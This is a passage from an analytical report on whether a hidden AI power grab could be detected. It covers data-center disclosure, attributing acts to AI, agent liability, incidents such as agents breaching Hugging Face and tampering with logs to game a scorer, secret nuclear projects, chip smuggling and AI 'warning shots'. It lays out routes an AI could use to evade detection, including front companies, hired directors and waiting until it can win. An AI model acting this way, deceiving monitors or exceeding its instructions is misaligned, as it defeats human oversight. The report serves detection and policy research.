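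These measures would help mainly by reducing false alarms. If nearly every honest developer disclosed its owner and tenant, the few that did not would be worth a visit. Suppose that developers withheld this information for only 1 percent of honest projects but for every illicit one. In the earlier example, the chance that a project with undisclosed details was illicit would then be about 9 percent, compared with 0.12 percent when developers withheld them for 80 percent of honest projects. An AI's front entity could defeat the test by inventing a plausible owner, but only if that owner survived checking.

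Disclosure is still far from that level. Texas law requires data centers that use at least 10 million gallons of water a year to report their use, yet fewer than one-fifth of the 341 data centers in a 2025 survey answered. ERCOT keeps information about individual projects private. Opposition can also make honest developers more secretive. Adrian Shelley, who directs the Texas office of the advocacy group Public Citizen, said companies now have an incentive to hide that a project is a data center for as long as they can, because opponents organize once they know.

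Local opposition could stop a dangerous buildout even if no one recognized the danger, for example because residents feared for their wells. In New Mexico, a data center campus for Oracle drew about 7,155 comments on its air-quality permits, and the state refused to let its gas pipeline cross public land. Oracle expected to deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect its first power in 2029. If ordinary disputes can delay one well-funded project by two years, a government would struggle to open whole zones of robot factories in a few months unless it could override such objections, as it can in *AI 2027*.

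Opponents have been much less successful at stopping projects altogether. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that local opposition rarely kills a well-funded project of this size. Legislators in at least 12 states had proposed moratoriums on data center construction by April 2026, but most of these affected places where little construction was planned. Maine, whose governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, had less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity.

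## Establishing who is behind an action

To recognize a trace as the work of an AI acquiring power, investigators must establish who is behind it, and ordinary methods can give them a correct but incomplete answer. An inspector who learns who owns a suspicious data center still does not know whether a person or an AI makes the decisions there. The owner may be a shell company like those that honest developers use, or a real firm renting space to a tenant it has never met.

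### From the act to the AI

Investigators trace an action to an account, then to the person who controls it, and then work out what part an AI played. For a burst of server rentals or a break-in at a company, billing or login records usually lead to the account or company in whose name somebody acted. Finding the person who controls the account can be harder, and may require passports, phone records and bank files from several countries. The AI's part can range from polishing a phishing email to choosing the target, and most of the evidence of its role is in the logs of the company that runs the model.

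Suppose, for illustration, that investigators who have noticed an act have a 90 percent chance of finding the account, then a 70 percent chance of finding the person, and then a 30 percent chance of asking about an AI and getting the right answer. Their chance of completing the chain is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 19 percent.

If they always found the account, the result would rise only to 21 percent. If they routinely looked for an AI and got the right answer 80 percent of the time, it would rise to about 50 percent.

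Investigators have several reasons to stop once they have traced an action to a person or firm. A prosecutor needs a defendant, a creditor needs someone who can pay, and a government imposing sanctions needs a target. Experience supports stopping there, because people planned practically every crime that police have solved. Blaming an AI also sounds like an excuse, and some suspects will use it as one.

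Police methods for identifying who is behind an action work well for ordinary crime. But if the director of a front entity took his instructions from an AI, police could secure his conviction on accurate evidence, including a salary that explained his motive, without learning that his employer was an AI. If he had dealt with that employer only by email and video call, he might not know this either.

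### Who answers for an agent's acts

American contract law attributes a program's actions to whoever uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no person was aware of what the programs did. The drafters' official comments compare the program to a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition to such programs. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by programs if the program's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

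A Canadian ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), applied similar reasoning to a chatbot. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about discounts for people traveling after a death in the family. It told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after the trip, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and Air Canada denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he rejected it. He ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts.

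Rivers did not need to find out why the chatbot had given the wrong answer. A rule that makes the deployer pay gives the victim someone to sue, but it removes a reason to investigate the AI. However, whoever receives the unexpected bill may complain.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law already allows a company with no human behind it. A founder would set up a limited liability company (LLC), sign an operating agreement that requires the company to act on a particular program's output, and then withdraw. The company could still own property, make contracts and go to court.

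Matthew Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes. Under the uniform LLC act, which many states follow, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, so the scheme works there only if the operating agreement can override that rule. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, accepted that the scheme could work but objected to its consequences. His *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argued that such companies would do best in crime, where having no human to punish helps most, and that governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they register. In March 2025 the US Treasury gave up one way of finding out when it exempted companies formed in the United States from a duty to report their real owners.

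A quiet takeover probably does not depend on whether Bayern's argument is right. A company with no members would have an unusual legal status, and its bank would ask who controlled it. An AI could avoid both problems by hiring a human director.

### One purchase by a personal agent

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts their users connect. They became available on December 2 to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Suppose a freelance designer connects her email and credit card to such an agent and asks it to keep her website running. A month later, her card statement shows $2,441 for a rented H100 GPU, or 720 hours at $3.39 an hour.

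The cloud company's records show when the machine started and whose account paid for it. Unless the company inspects what its customers run, it can't tell whether the machine serves a website or runs a copy of an AI. The bank sees only a payee and an amount. Both sets of records identify the designer, and by default the law treats the contract as hers. The evidence of how the purchase happened is in her conversations with the agent and in OpenAI's logs of the agent's actions, if OpenAI has kept them.

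Three explanations fit the records at the bank and the cloud company equally well. The designer may have wanted the server and used the agent to rent it. The agent may have persuaded her that she needed one. Or the agent may have exceeded its instructions and rented the server without asking.

| Evidence | She used the agent | The agent persuaded her | The agent exceeded its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
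| Who first suggested the server | She did | The agent, perhaps weeks earlier | The agent, in its own working notes |
| Her approval | A direct order | A "yes" to the agent's proposal | None, or approval for something smaller |
| Her reasons | She had them before the conversation | She repeats the agent's claims, some of them false | She learns of the purchase from the bill |
| What the server was doing | Work she wanted | Work she cannot fully explain | Work she never asked for |
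| Other users of the same model | No common pattern | Many received the same suggestion | Many have similar unrequested purchases |

Persuasion is the hardest to establish. A designer who acted on good advice and one who acted on a manipulative proposal would both have clicked "yes", and recommending useful services is part of an agent's job. Investigators would have to show that the agent lied or hid something, and that the purchase served a purpose other than hers. The best evidence is a comparison with other users, which only the provider can make. A single bad recommendation looks like a mistake, but it no longer does if the agent recommended the same thing to ten thousand people and all their servers then ran the same software.

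An outsider could also have taken over the agent, for example by stealing the designer's password or by hiding instructions on a web page that the agent read. To the designer, this would look just like the agent exceeding its instructions.

The size of the bill affects whether anyone asks who was behind it. The designer would probably dispute $2,441 but might overlook $20. If the agent had persuaded her, she would have expected the charge and had nothing to report.

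### Who got the blame in real cases

AI companies often know what their models did but not who was ultimately behind it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used its Claude model against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts, and published its findings in November.

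It concluded that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At its busiest, the model made several requests a second, faster than any person could type. It also read far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analyzing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a human reader. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. The operators had persuaded Claude to help by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

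Anthropic blamed the campaign on a Chinese state-sponsored group but gave no reasons in its report. In its *Threat intelligence report* (2026), it called the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored. Its published evidence about the AI's role is therefore much stronger than its evidence about who was responsible.

The chain was also incomplete in an influence operation that Anthropic detected in March 2025 and reported in April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1054*. Anthropic banned an actor who sold political influence as a service and used Claude to run more than a hundred social media accounts. Claude also decided when the accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts, according to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited for hundreds of fake political personas*. The accounts were supposed to answer accusations of being bots with humor or sarcasm.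 The operation resembled state-sponsored campaigns, but investigators found no link to a government.

In the Binance theft, investigators named the culprits before the public knew that an AI tool was involved. The hackers took about $6.3 billion on October 29, 2026. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea, as Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. It attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a hacking group it had already blamed for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit (Greig 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The FBI also published the addresses that held the stolen coins. Binance's chief executive said the attackers had destroyed tools and traces as they went. North Korea denies involvement.

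Binance explained the AI tool's part on November 3. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that one engineer had downloaded a tampered program in June and another had downloaded malicious code in September after a fake job interview. On October 20 the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. Nine days later they emptied the wallets. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that none of the other steps required an AI model (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive targets, but that is weaker evidence than a log of what a model did.

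The laundering that followed shows that speed alone proves little. The blockchain security firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through about 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds, but its co-founder thought ordinary automation under human supervision was more likely than an AI agent. Anthropic could treat a high rate of requests as evidence about Claude because it could also see the requests. It was also unclear which people were moving the money at this stage. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that the group quickly passes stolen money to Chinese launderers, so observers who think they are watching North Korea are actually watching the launderers.

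### An attack by AI systems that nobody had ordered

The clearest case of AI systems exceeding their instructions occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on a set of problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

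Hugging Face recognized that an AI had broken into its systems before it knew whose AI it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system that worked through a swarm of short-lived computing environments. Staff used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days, but they could not tell which model the attacker had used or whether a company hosted it. They reported the break-in to law enforcement. The public learned the source five days after the disclosure, when OpenAI named its own models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

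OpenAI had not known either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had reached its data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, staff found the evidence on July 20, and the company went public on July 21. The ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* are counted from the start of the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

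OpenAI found that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services and had relayed traffic through one of them. An investigator who traced that traffic only as far as the account could have wrongly blamed its owner.

Establishing the motive took another month. In July OpenAI believed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. The evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research then read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. On August 26 they reported that the agents already had a way to produce answers, which the agents had worked out within hours of finding one another on an improvised message board. The agents had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass off their answers as legitimate. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, and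 700 of those agents joined the attack.

OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, which Forlini considers an important omission. Nobody suggests that OpenAI told the agents to attack another company, but without the prompt, outsiders cannot judge how much its wording encouraged them to go to extremes.

### A strike with a known attacker and an unknown cause

The main question about the Minab school strike is what went wrong, rather than which country was responsible. The strike killed about 120 children in Iran during the US-Israeli war that began on February 28, 2026. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes reports, based on accounts from US officials, that the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not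 released its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the war began.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). To determine the system's role, investigators would need to know what it showed its operators, what they checked, and what they would have done without it. The military, which is itself under investigation, holds most of the records that could show this.

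### How much the logs can settle

Most of these cases lend some support to the objection. Once somebody noticed an intrusion, attribution usually took days or weeks, far less than the 18 months allowed for recognition and response in an earlier example. AI agents can also leave fuller records than human conspirators, because they write out their reasoning and a provider can store every request. METR and Redwood needed those records to correct the account of the agents' motive.

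Attempts to hide who is behind an action can end up in the same logs as the action. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed even though the operators disguised their location when they used ChatGPT. They had asked the model to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian, and that request was evidence that they were.

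Logs are less reliable when the AI wants to hide. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran what METR and Redwood called a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Investigators reconstructed the episode anyway, which supports the objection, but the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not investigators. An AI planning a takeover would have more reason to deceive investigators too.

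No provider sees everything, either. Anthropic points out that it can see only how people use Claude. Anyone, including an attacker, can download an open-weight model, one whose files are public, and run it without sending a provider any data. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines for its investigation after commercial models refused to process the attack commands. It counted it as an advantage that no attack data or credentials left its systems.

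Investigators can also no longer tell who carried out an operation from the skill behind it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the method of the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of actor it investigated, and that anyone can download similar attack software. A well-executed break-in could now come from a government, a small gang or an AI acting for itself. An AI could also imitate a known group so that investigators would blame that group. Money is harder to disguise in this way, because somebody eventually has to spend it.

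All these investigations also began with a victim or a broken rule. An AI that earned its money and paid its bills would give investigators neither. If it ran its own copy of a model on rented servers, no provider would have a log of its reasoning either.

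## Checking the estimate against secret projects that were found

The investigations in the previous section all began with a victim or a broken rule, and a hidden buildout may involve neither. The estimates of how visible a data center is were also tested only on sites that nobody was trying to hide. The best available check is the record of large projects that people did hide. Governments have secretly built nuclear plants, and businesses have kept banned computers running or smuggled restricted chips. Outsiders have since worked out roughly when most of these projects began.

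The comparison is imperfect. A government can refuse inspectors, guard its sites with soldiers and jail people who talk. A front company can do none of this, so a private AI project should be easier to expose than a state's. But foreign intelligence agencies already suspected the governments that hid nuclear plants and watched them for years, while nobody would have reason to watch an unknown company. These governments also depended on scientists and officials whom rivals could recruit or steal from. An AI might need fewer people, and could hire some who did not know what they were building.

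Servers are also ordinary goods, whereas a uranium centrifuge has few innocent uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges secret AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons programs. The only inputs to such research with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips.

### Natanz and Fordow

Iran secretly built two plants to enrich uranium. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, if enriched further, be used in bombs. Work on the first plant, near Natanz, probably began in 2000, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Iran's Natanz Facility* (2003), although Iran Watch gives 2001. The plant's two largest buildings were underground and covered about 60,000 square meters, about 30 times the floor area needed for the machines in a 10-megawatt data center.

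Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), by the nuclear weapons scholar Jeffrey Lewis, reconstructs how the secret Iranian site at Natanz was found. American analysts began to suspect that Iran had an enrichment plant there around the end of 2001, from reconnaissance images and information about Iran's purchases. In mid-2002 the United States gave the coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. The public learned of the plant that August from an Iranian exile group, the NCRI, which got the plant's purpose wrong. Lewis thinks somebody had leaked the American findings to the group. He also thinks the United States knew so much partly because it had recruited a member of the smuggling network that supplied Iran.

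Once inspectors were at Natanz, American officials reasoned that Iran would need a second hidden plant if it wanted a bomb. They searched for one and found it at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Fox News describes several sources of evidence, including spy satellite photographs of the digging. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* uses commercial images to place the start of the enrichment plant's construction between January 2006 and June 2007. However, the site had older tunnels, and Iran maintained that its nuclear agency took it over only in the second half of 2007.

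Pictures of digging revealed Iran's secret Fordow site long before anyone could say with confidence what it was for. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), officials said they had known of the site for several years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, they were not highly confident that it was for enrichment until 2009. The tunnels were on a Revolutionary Guard base, and only the most senior people in Iran's nuclear agency knew about the plant, according to American talking points published by the Institute for Science and International Security.

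The officials kept quiet while they gathered evidence. Iran declared the plant on September 21, 2009, after learning, according to the United States, that it had been discovered. Western leaders announced it publicly four days later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that in October inspectors found construction well advanced but no centrifuges installed. Iran planned to start the plant in 2011.

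### Al Kibar

Syria hid its project for longer. It began building a nuclear reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, between April 26 and August 4, 2001, according to IAEA findings reported by the Jewish Policy Center. North Korea helped with the design, and extra outer walls concealed the building's shape. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad’s nuclear secrets* (2026), a magazine investigation, reports that the general in charge distrusted electronic messages and sent sensitive plans on paper, in wax-sealed envelopes carried by motorcycle couriers. Technicians at the site knew only their own part of the job.

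The Jerusalem Post reports that Israeli military intelligence learned in September 2002 that Syria was starting a secret nuclear project, but did not learn what the project was. Amos Yadlin, who later headed the service, put its knowledge in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100". The breakthrough came in March 2007, when Israeli agents entered the Vienna home of the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission while he was at an IAEA meeting. In less than an hour, they copied photographs of the reactor's interior from his computer. The photographs helped Israel persuade the United States that the building was not a warehouse.

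American intelligence had been equally slow. In a speech quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2008), the director of the CIA said the agency had known of nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea since the late 1990s but identified the reactor only in spring 2007. Israeli military intelligence estimated that the reactor could start in about two months. Israel bombed it on September 6, 2007. A research institute published satellite pictures of the site in October, but NTI recounts that some experts, including the head of the IAEA, still doubted that it had been a reactor. The United States released photographs of the interior in April 2008.

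### Silos under inflatable domes

Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, describes how outsiders found Chinese missile silos without any secret sources. A short Chinese state television video of a military exercise led Hans Kristensen, his colleague at the Federation of American Scientists, to an unknown missile training area of 1,000 square kilometers. Inflatable domes covered the silos under construction there, keeping out the desert weather and blocking the view of satellites. The domes also made the silos easy to recognize. In 2021 Korda and other researchers searched pictures of northern China for the same domes, and within a month they had found three more fields with room for 320 silos.

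The US command responsible for nuclear weapons quickly confirmed the finds. Two political scientists writing on Good Authority thought the command had probably known about the silos long before. They also reported speculation that China wanted outsiders to see the sites, so that rivals would have to guess which silos held missiles. If so, this case is weak evidence about real concealment.

### Mining machines and smuggled chips

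The other two cases involve computing equipment, so they resemble a hidden AI project more closely. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that make trillions of guesses a second to earn new coins. China banned mining in June 2021. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), China's reported share of the world's mining fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 percent in September. According to the report, miners could hardly have built that much hidden capacity in a month. More likely, many had never stopped, and the data missed them for two months because they disguised their locations by routing their connections through other countries.

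China's share in January 2022 was 21 percent, or about 40 million trillion guesses a second. Assuming 50 joules per trillion guesses, which is between the efficiency of the newest machines then in use and that of older ones, the miners were drawing

40 million × 50 watts = 2 gigawatts.

That is as much as two million H100s would use. The miners managed it partly by using many small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. Mining machines work independently, so they are easy to divide among sites. An AI could divide its running copies in much the same way, though training a large model that way is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a government could probably hide a group of 5,000 AI chips, and it recommends tracking chips rather than buildings.

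The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Gregory Allen told the House science committee that he had found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024. By the middle of that year, journalists had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. When smugglers heard that an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers already sent to China onto other machines.

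*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The evidence came from six news outlets and 132 advertisements on Chinese marketplaces. Smugglers used overseas shell companies and labeled shipments as tea or toys.

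American prosecutors have since charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips and servers. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 in cases known from prosecutors and the press, many of them unproven. It estimated that the true total, including undetected smuggling, was 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power.

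### How long each secret lasted

The times in brackets run from the start of the work.

| Project | Work began | First outside detection | Public disclosure | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 2000 or 2001 | About the end of 2001 (up to 2 years) | August 2002 (8–31 months) | Excavations, purchases and probably an informant |
| Fordow | January 2006 to June 2007 | Secret site: some years before 2009. Enrichment plant: 2009 (1½–3½ years) | September 2009 (27–44 months) | Digging, then other intelligence |
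| Al Kibar | April to August 2001 | Nuclear project: September 2002 (13–17 months). Reactor: March 2007 (about 5½–6 years) | April 2008 (about 7 years) | Photographs on an official's computer |
| Chinese silo fields | Not stated by Korda | Probably before 2021, by the US military | June and July 2021 | A television video, then the domes |
| Bitcoin mining in China | Continued after the June 2021 ban | Data for September 2021 (3 months) | Press in December 2021, data in May 2022 (6–11 months) | Location data from groups of miners |
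| Chips smuggled to China | Between October 2023 and early 2024 | Mid-2024 (under a year) | Mid-2024 (under a year) | Smugglers who talked to reporters |

Defenders of the objection can point out that outsiders identified all three nuclear plants before they were finished, and identified Natanz about three years before its planned completion. A takeover that needed a large robot industry would give outsiders at least as much time. By the earlier calculation, reaching 100 million robots would take more than five years even if growth kept accelerating. Outsiders identified Natanz and Fordow well within that period, but took a few months longer than that to identify Al Kibar.

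Commercial satellites have also improved since those plants came to light. Korda writes that the resolution of the best affordable images has gone from about one meter to 25 centimeters in 16 years. Some companies photograph the whole globe every day. Radar satellites work at night and through clouds, and analysts can compare their images to see that vehicles have disturbed a dirt road.

The comparison gives much less reason to expect detection in time if the AI needs only computers. In EleutherAI's model of gradual loss of control, the fastest failures take about five months, and xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. Nobody would have recognized Fordow or Al Kibar that quickly. The nuclear plants also needed years of construction before they could produce anything, which gave investigators time to find them. Servers work as soon as they are switched on, and both the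 miners and the smugglers' customers were using their machines before outsiders had measured the problem.

A secret project also has to be recognized early enough for a government to respond. Israel acted about as fast as a government could be expected to, but it still struck six months after its agents copied the photographs.

### What the footprint could not reveal

Physical footprints mattered at Natanz, Fordow and the silo fields. At Al Kibar, satellites photographed the building, which stood in open desert for years, but photographs of the interior established its purpose. Reporters learned about the chip-smuggling networks mostly from participants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accordingly expects whistleblower programs and interviews to work well, and CNAS proposes paying people who report smuggling.

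These methods depend on somebody who knows the secret. The Syrian official had photographs of the reactor because the project needed human managers. An AI could keep its plans on its own servers and tell an electrician or a company director only what the job requires. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so there are fewer possible informants.

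Investigators also knew where to look. Officials searched Iran for a second plant because they already knew of one, and Israel watched Syria because the two countries were enemies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends that agencies look for secret AI projects the same way, by first listing the people and organizations most likely to break the rules. A front organization with a clean record would not be on that list. Sting operations, which the paper also suggests, seem more promising because an AI that wants computers has to approach somebody who owns them. Undercover officers could pose as chip owners willing to rent without asking questions.

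### After discovery

Iran kept building Natanz after the world knew about it. The plant had about 160 working centrifuges in early 2003 and about 8,700 installed by November 2009, although the UN Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium. But exposure brought inspectors to the site, and American officials argued that the inspectors would notice any attempt to make bomb material there, so Iran would have to start again elsewhere.

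Bitcoin mining recovered too. Four years after the ban, China had 14 percent of the world total, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, which attributes the recovery partly to cheap electricity and a boom in data centers. Newspapers exposed the smuggling of computing power into China in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about three times as much in 2025, although tighter export rules had also increased demand. Only Al Kibar ended soon after outsiders identified it, because another country bombed it.

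Most of these government responses were slow because the builders had protectors or customers, or because enforcement was easy to evade. CNAS calculates that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than twice the yearly budget for enforcing the US export rules. Governments might respond far more forcefully to an AI that was trying to take over than to a bitcoin mine, but an AI that made money for its human partners could benefit from the same weakness.

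### The projects missing from the table

The table includes only secret projects that somebody found. It would look the same whether outsiders had found six out of six projects or six out of 60. The delays before discovery have the same bias, because a project that began in 2010 and will stay secret until 2040 cannot yet add its 30 years to the average.

Syria kept part of its nuclear program hidden even while it was under suspicion. Until 2026, outsiders thought the program consisted mainly of the reactor that Israel had destroyed. In July 2026, the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad told the IAEA about another site. Inspectors had to tear down walls to reach about 73 tonnes of uranium metal hidden there, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). CNA's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026)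 reports that the agency also identified a plant that had made the reactor's fuel. Foreign spies and inspectors had been studying Syria for almost two decades, but the uranium was found because the new government disclosed the site.

A detection record can also look perfect because missed cases were never counted. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that an international network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, but North Korea had announced all six. A test that the network missed and no government announced would not be in the count. The evidence on the Vela incident, a possible nuclear explosion in 1979, is mixed, and nobody has established whether it was a test.

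The paper nevertheless gives reasons to think that few countries have kept nuclear weapons programs secret for long. One purpose of the weapons is to deter rivals, which works only if rivals know about them, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Of the ten states widely thought to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. Neither reason applies well to an AI, which would gain nothing by announcing itself before it was safe from attack and would have no successor to reveal what it had hidden.

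To estimate chip smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggled chips, with a median of 25 percent, drawing partly on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Under that assumption, between one and 36 chips escaped notice for every four detected. Epoch AI says the evidence does not allow a confident choice within this range. The figures also concern a trade with dozens of sellers who need to find customers.

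The nuclear cases can still be compared with the data center estimates, which give the chance that outsiders identify a site by the end of its first year of operation. For most data centers, that is 30 to 42 months after work starts. Outsiders identified Natanz within that time, and probably Fordow, but not Al Kibar. Two out of three is within the 60 to 90 percent estimated for a deliberately hidden 100-megawatt site, but three cases are very few, and counting projects that were never found would lower the figure. The nuclear cases do not test the 20 to 60 percent estimated for a hidden 10-megawatt site, though the Chinese miners, who spread about 2 gigawatts over small sites, are a reason to prefer the lower half of that range.

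## Judging whether conflict would cause visible harm first

Defenders of the conflict version of the objection expect people to resist losing control, so an AI would have to use sabotage, coercion or violence. They also expect AI to improve gradually, so weaker systems should try this before stronger ones and fail visibly. Harm would then come before defeat, warning people while they could still act.

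The argument doesn't depend on the size of the AI's data center, so it could hold even if the AI ran entirely on rented or stolen servers. It fails if the AI waits until it can win, wins people over without a fight, or does harm that people mistake for something else. Even a warning that people understand helps only if they act on it.

### What counts as a warning

The chance of a warning shot depends on how bad a failure has to be to count as one. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, used a strict definition in the discussion of his essay *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. He defined a warning shot for a particular danger as a case in which a deployed model causes obvious real-world harm because of that danger. Catching a model lying in a laboratory test would not count under this definition, even though the developer would learn something from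 it.

A critic in the same discussion gave odds for failures of different severity. The critic assumed that AI progress is continuous and that developers have not solved the problem by the time AIs capable of deliberately causing that much damage are doing a significant share of the work.

| Kind of failure | Critic's odds that it happens |
|---|---|
| Some damage, mostly to reputation and trust | 95% |
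| Comparable to acts that the law punishes | 90% |
| A lot of damage, and huge news | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

The critic reasoned from experience with people, who deceive one another all the time even though they can't take over the world. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face probably belongs in the second row, since breaking into another company's computers is a crime. It is less clear that the attack meets Hubinger's definition, because the agents were taking part in an internal test.

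People can also change their standard for a warning after the event. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that the usual definition of a warning shot is circular, because people promise to take a risk seriously once there is a warning shot but count an event as one only if it convinces them. Anyone relying on the conflict branch should therefore say in advance what kind of event would change their mind.

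### Waiting until it can win

Karnofsky expected some warning signs but doubted that people could use them to stop a takeover. He pointed to civil wars and revolutions, in which people start fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to coordinate and win. Until then, rebels mostly avoid isolated attacks that would fail. A reader objected that, unlike a civil war, which divides people with competing interests, an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, so people would have a reason to unite as soon as they saw it coming. The reader did not think this a strong objection, because humanity has a mixed record on global problems.

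Events in 2026 support that caution. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories agreed about the danger, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they acknowledged competition kept any one laboratory from slowing down by itself. An AI caught attacking people might unite them better than a forecast does, but they would first have to agree that it was attacking people.

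An AI that waits needs goals that reach beyond its current task and a good sense of its own strength. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures* describes a system that could wait. It understands how its developers train it and how they think, and it earns the most reward by appearing safe while they are in charge. A commenter on Hubinger's essay argued that if AIs learn to deceive people and to judge their own chances before they are able to take over, the first attempt will probably succeed, even if every ability improves gradually. The commenter compared them to a crew planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until they have enough support. The critic accepted that a takeover might succeed without an earlier failed attempt, but still expected lesser deceptions to be discovered.

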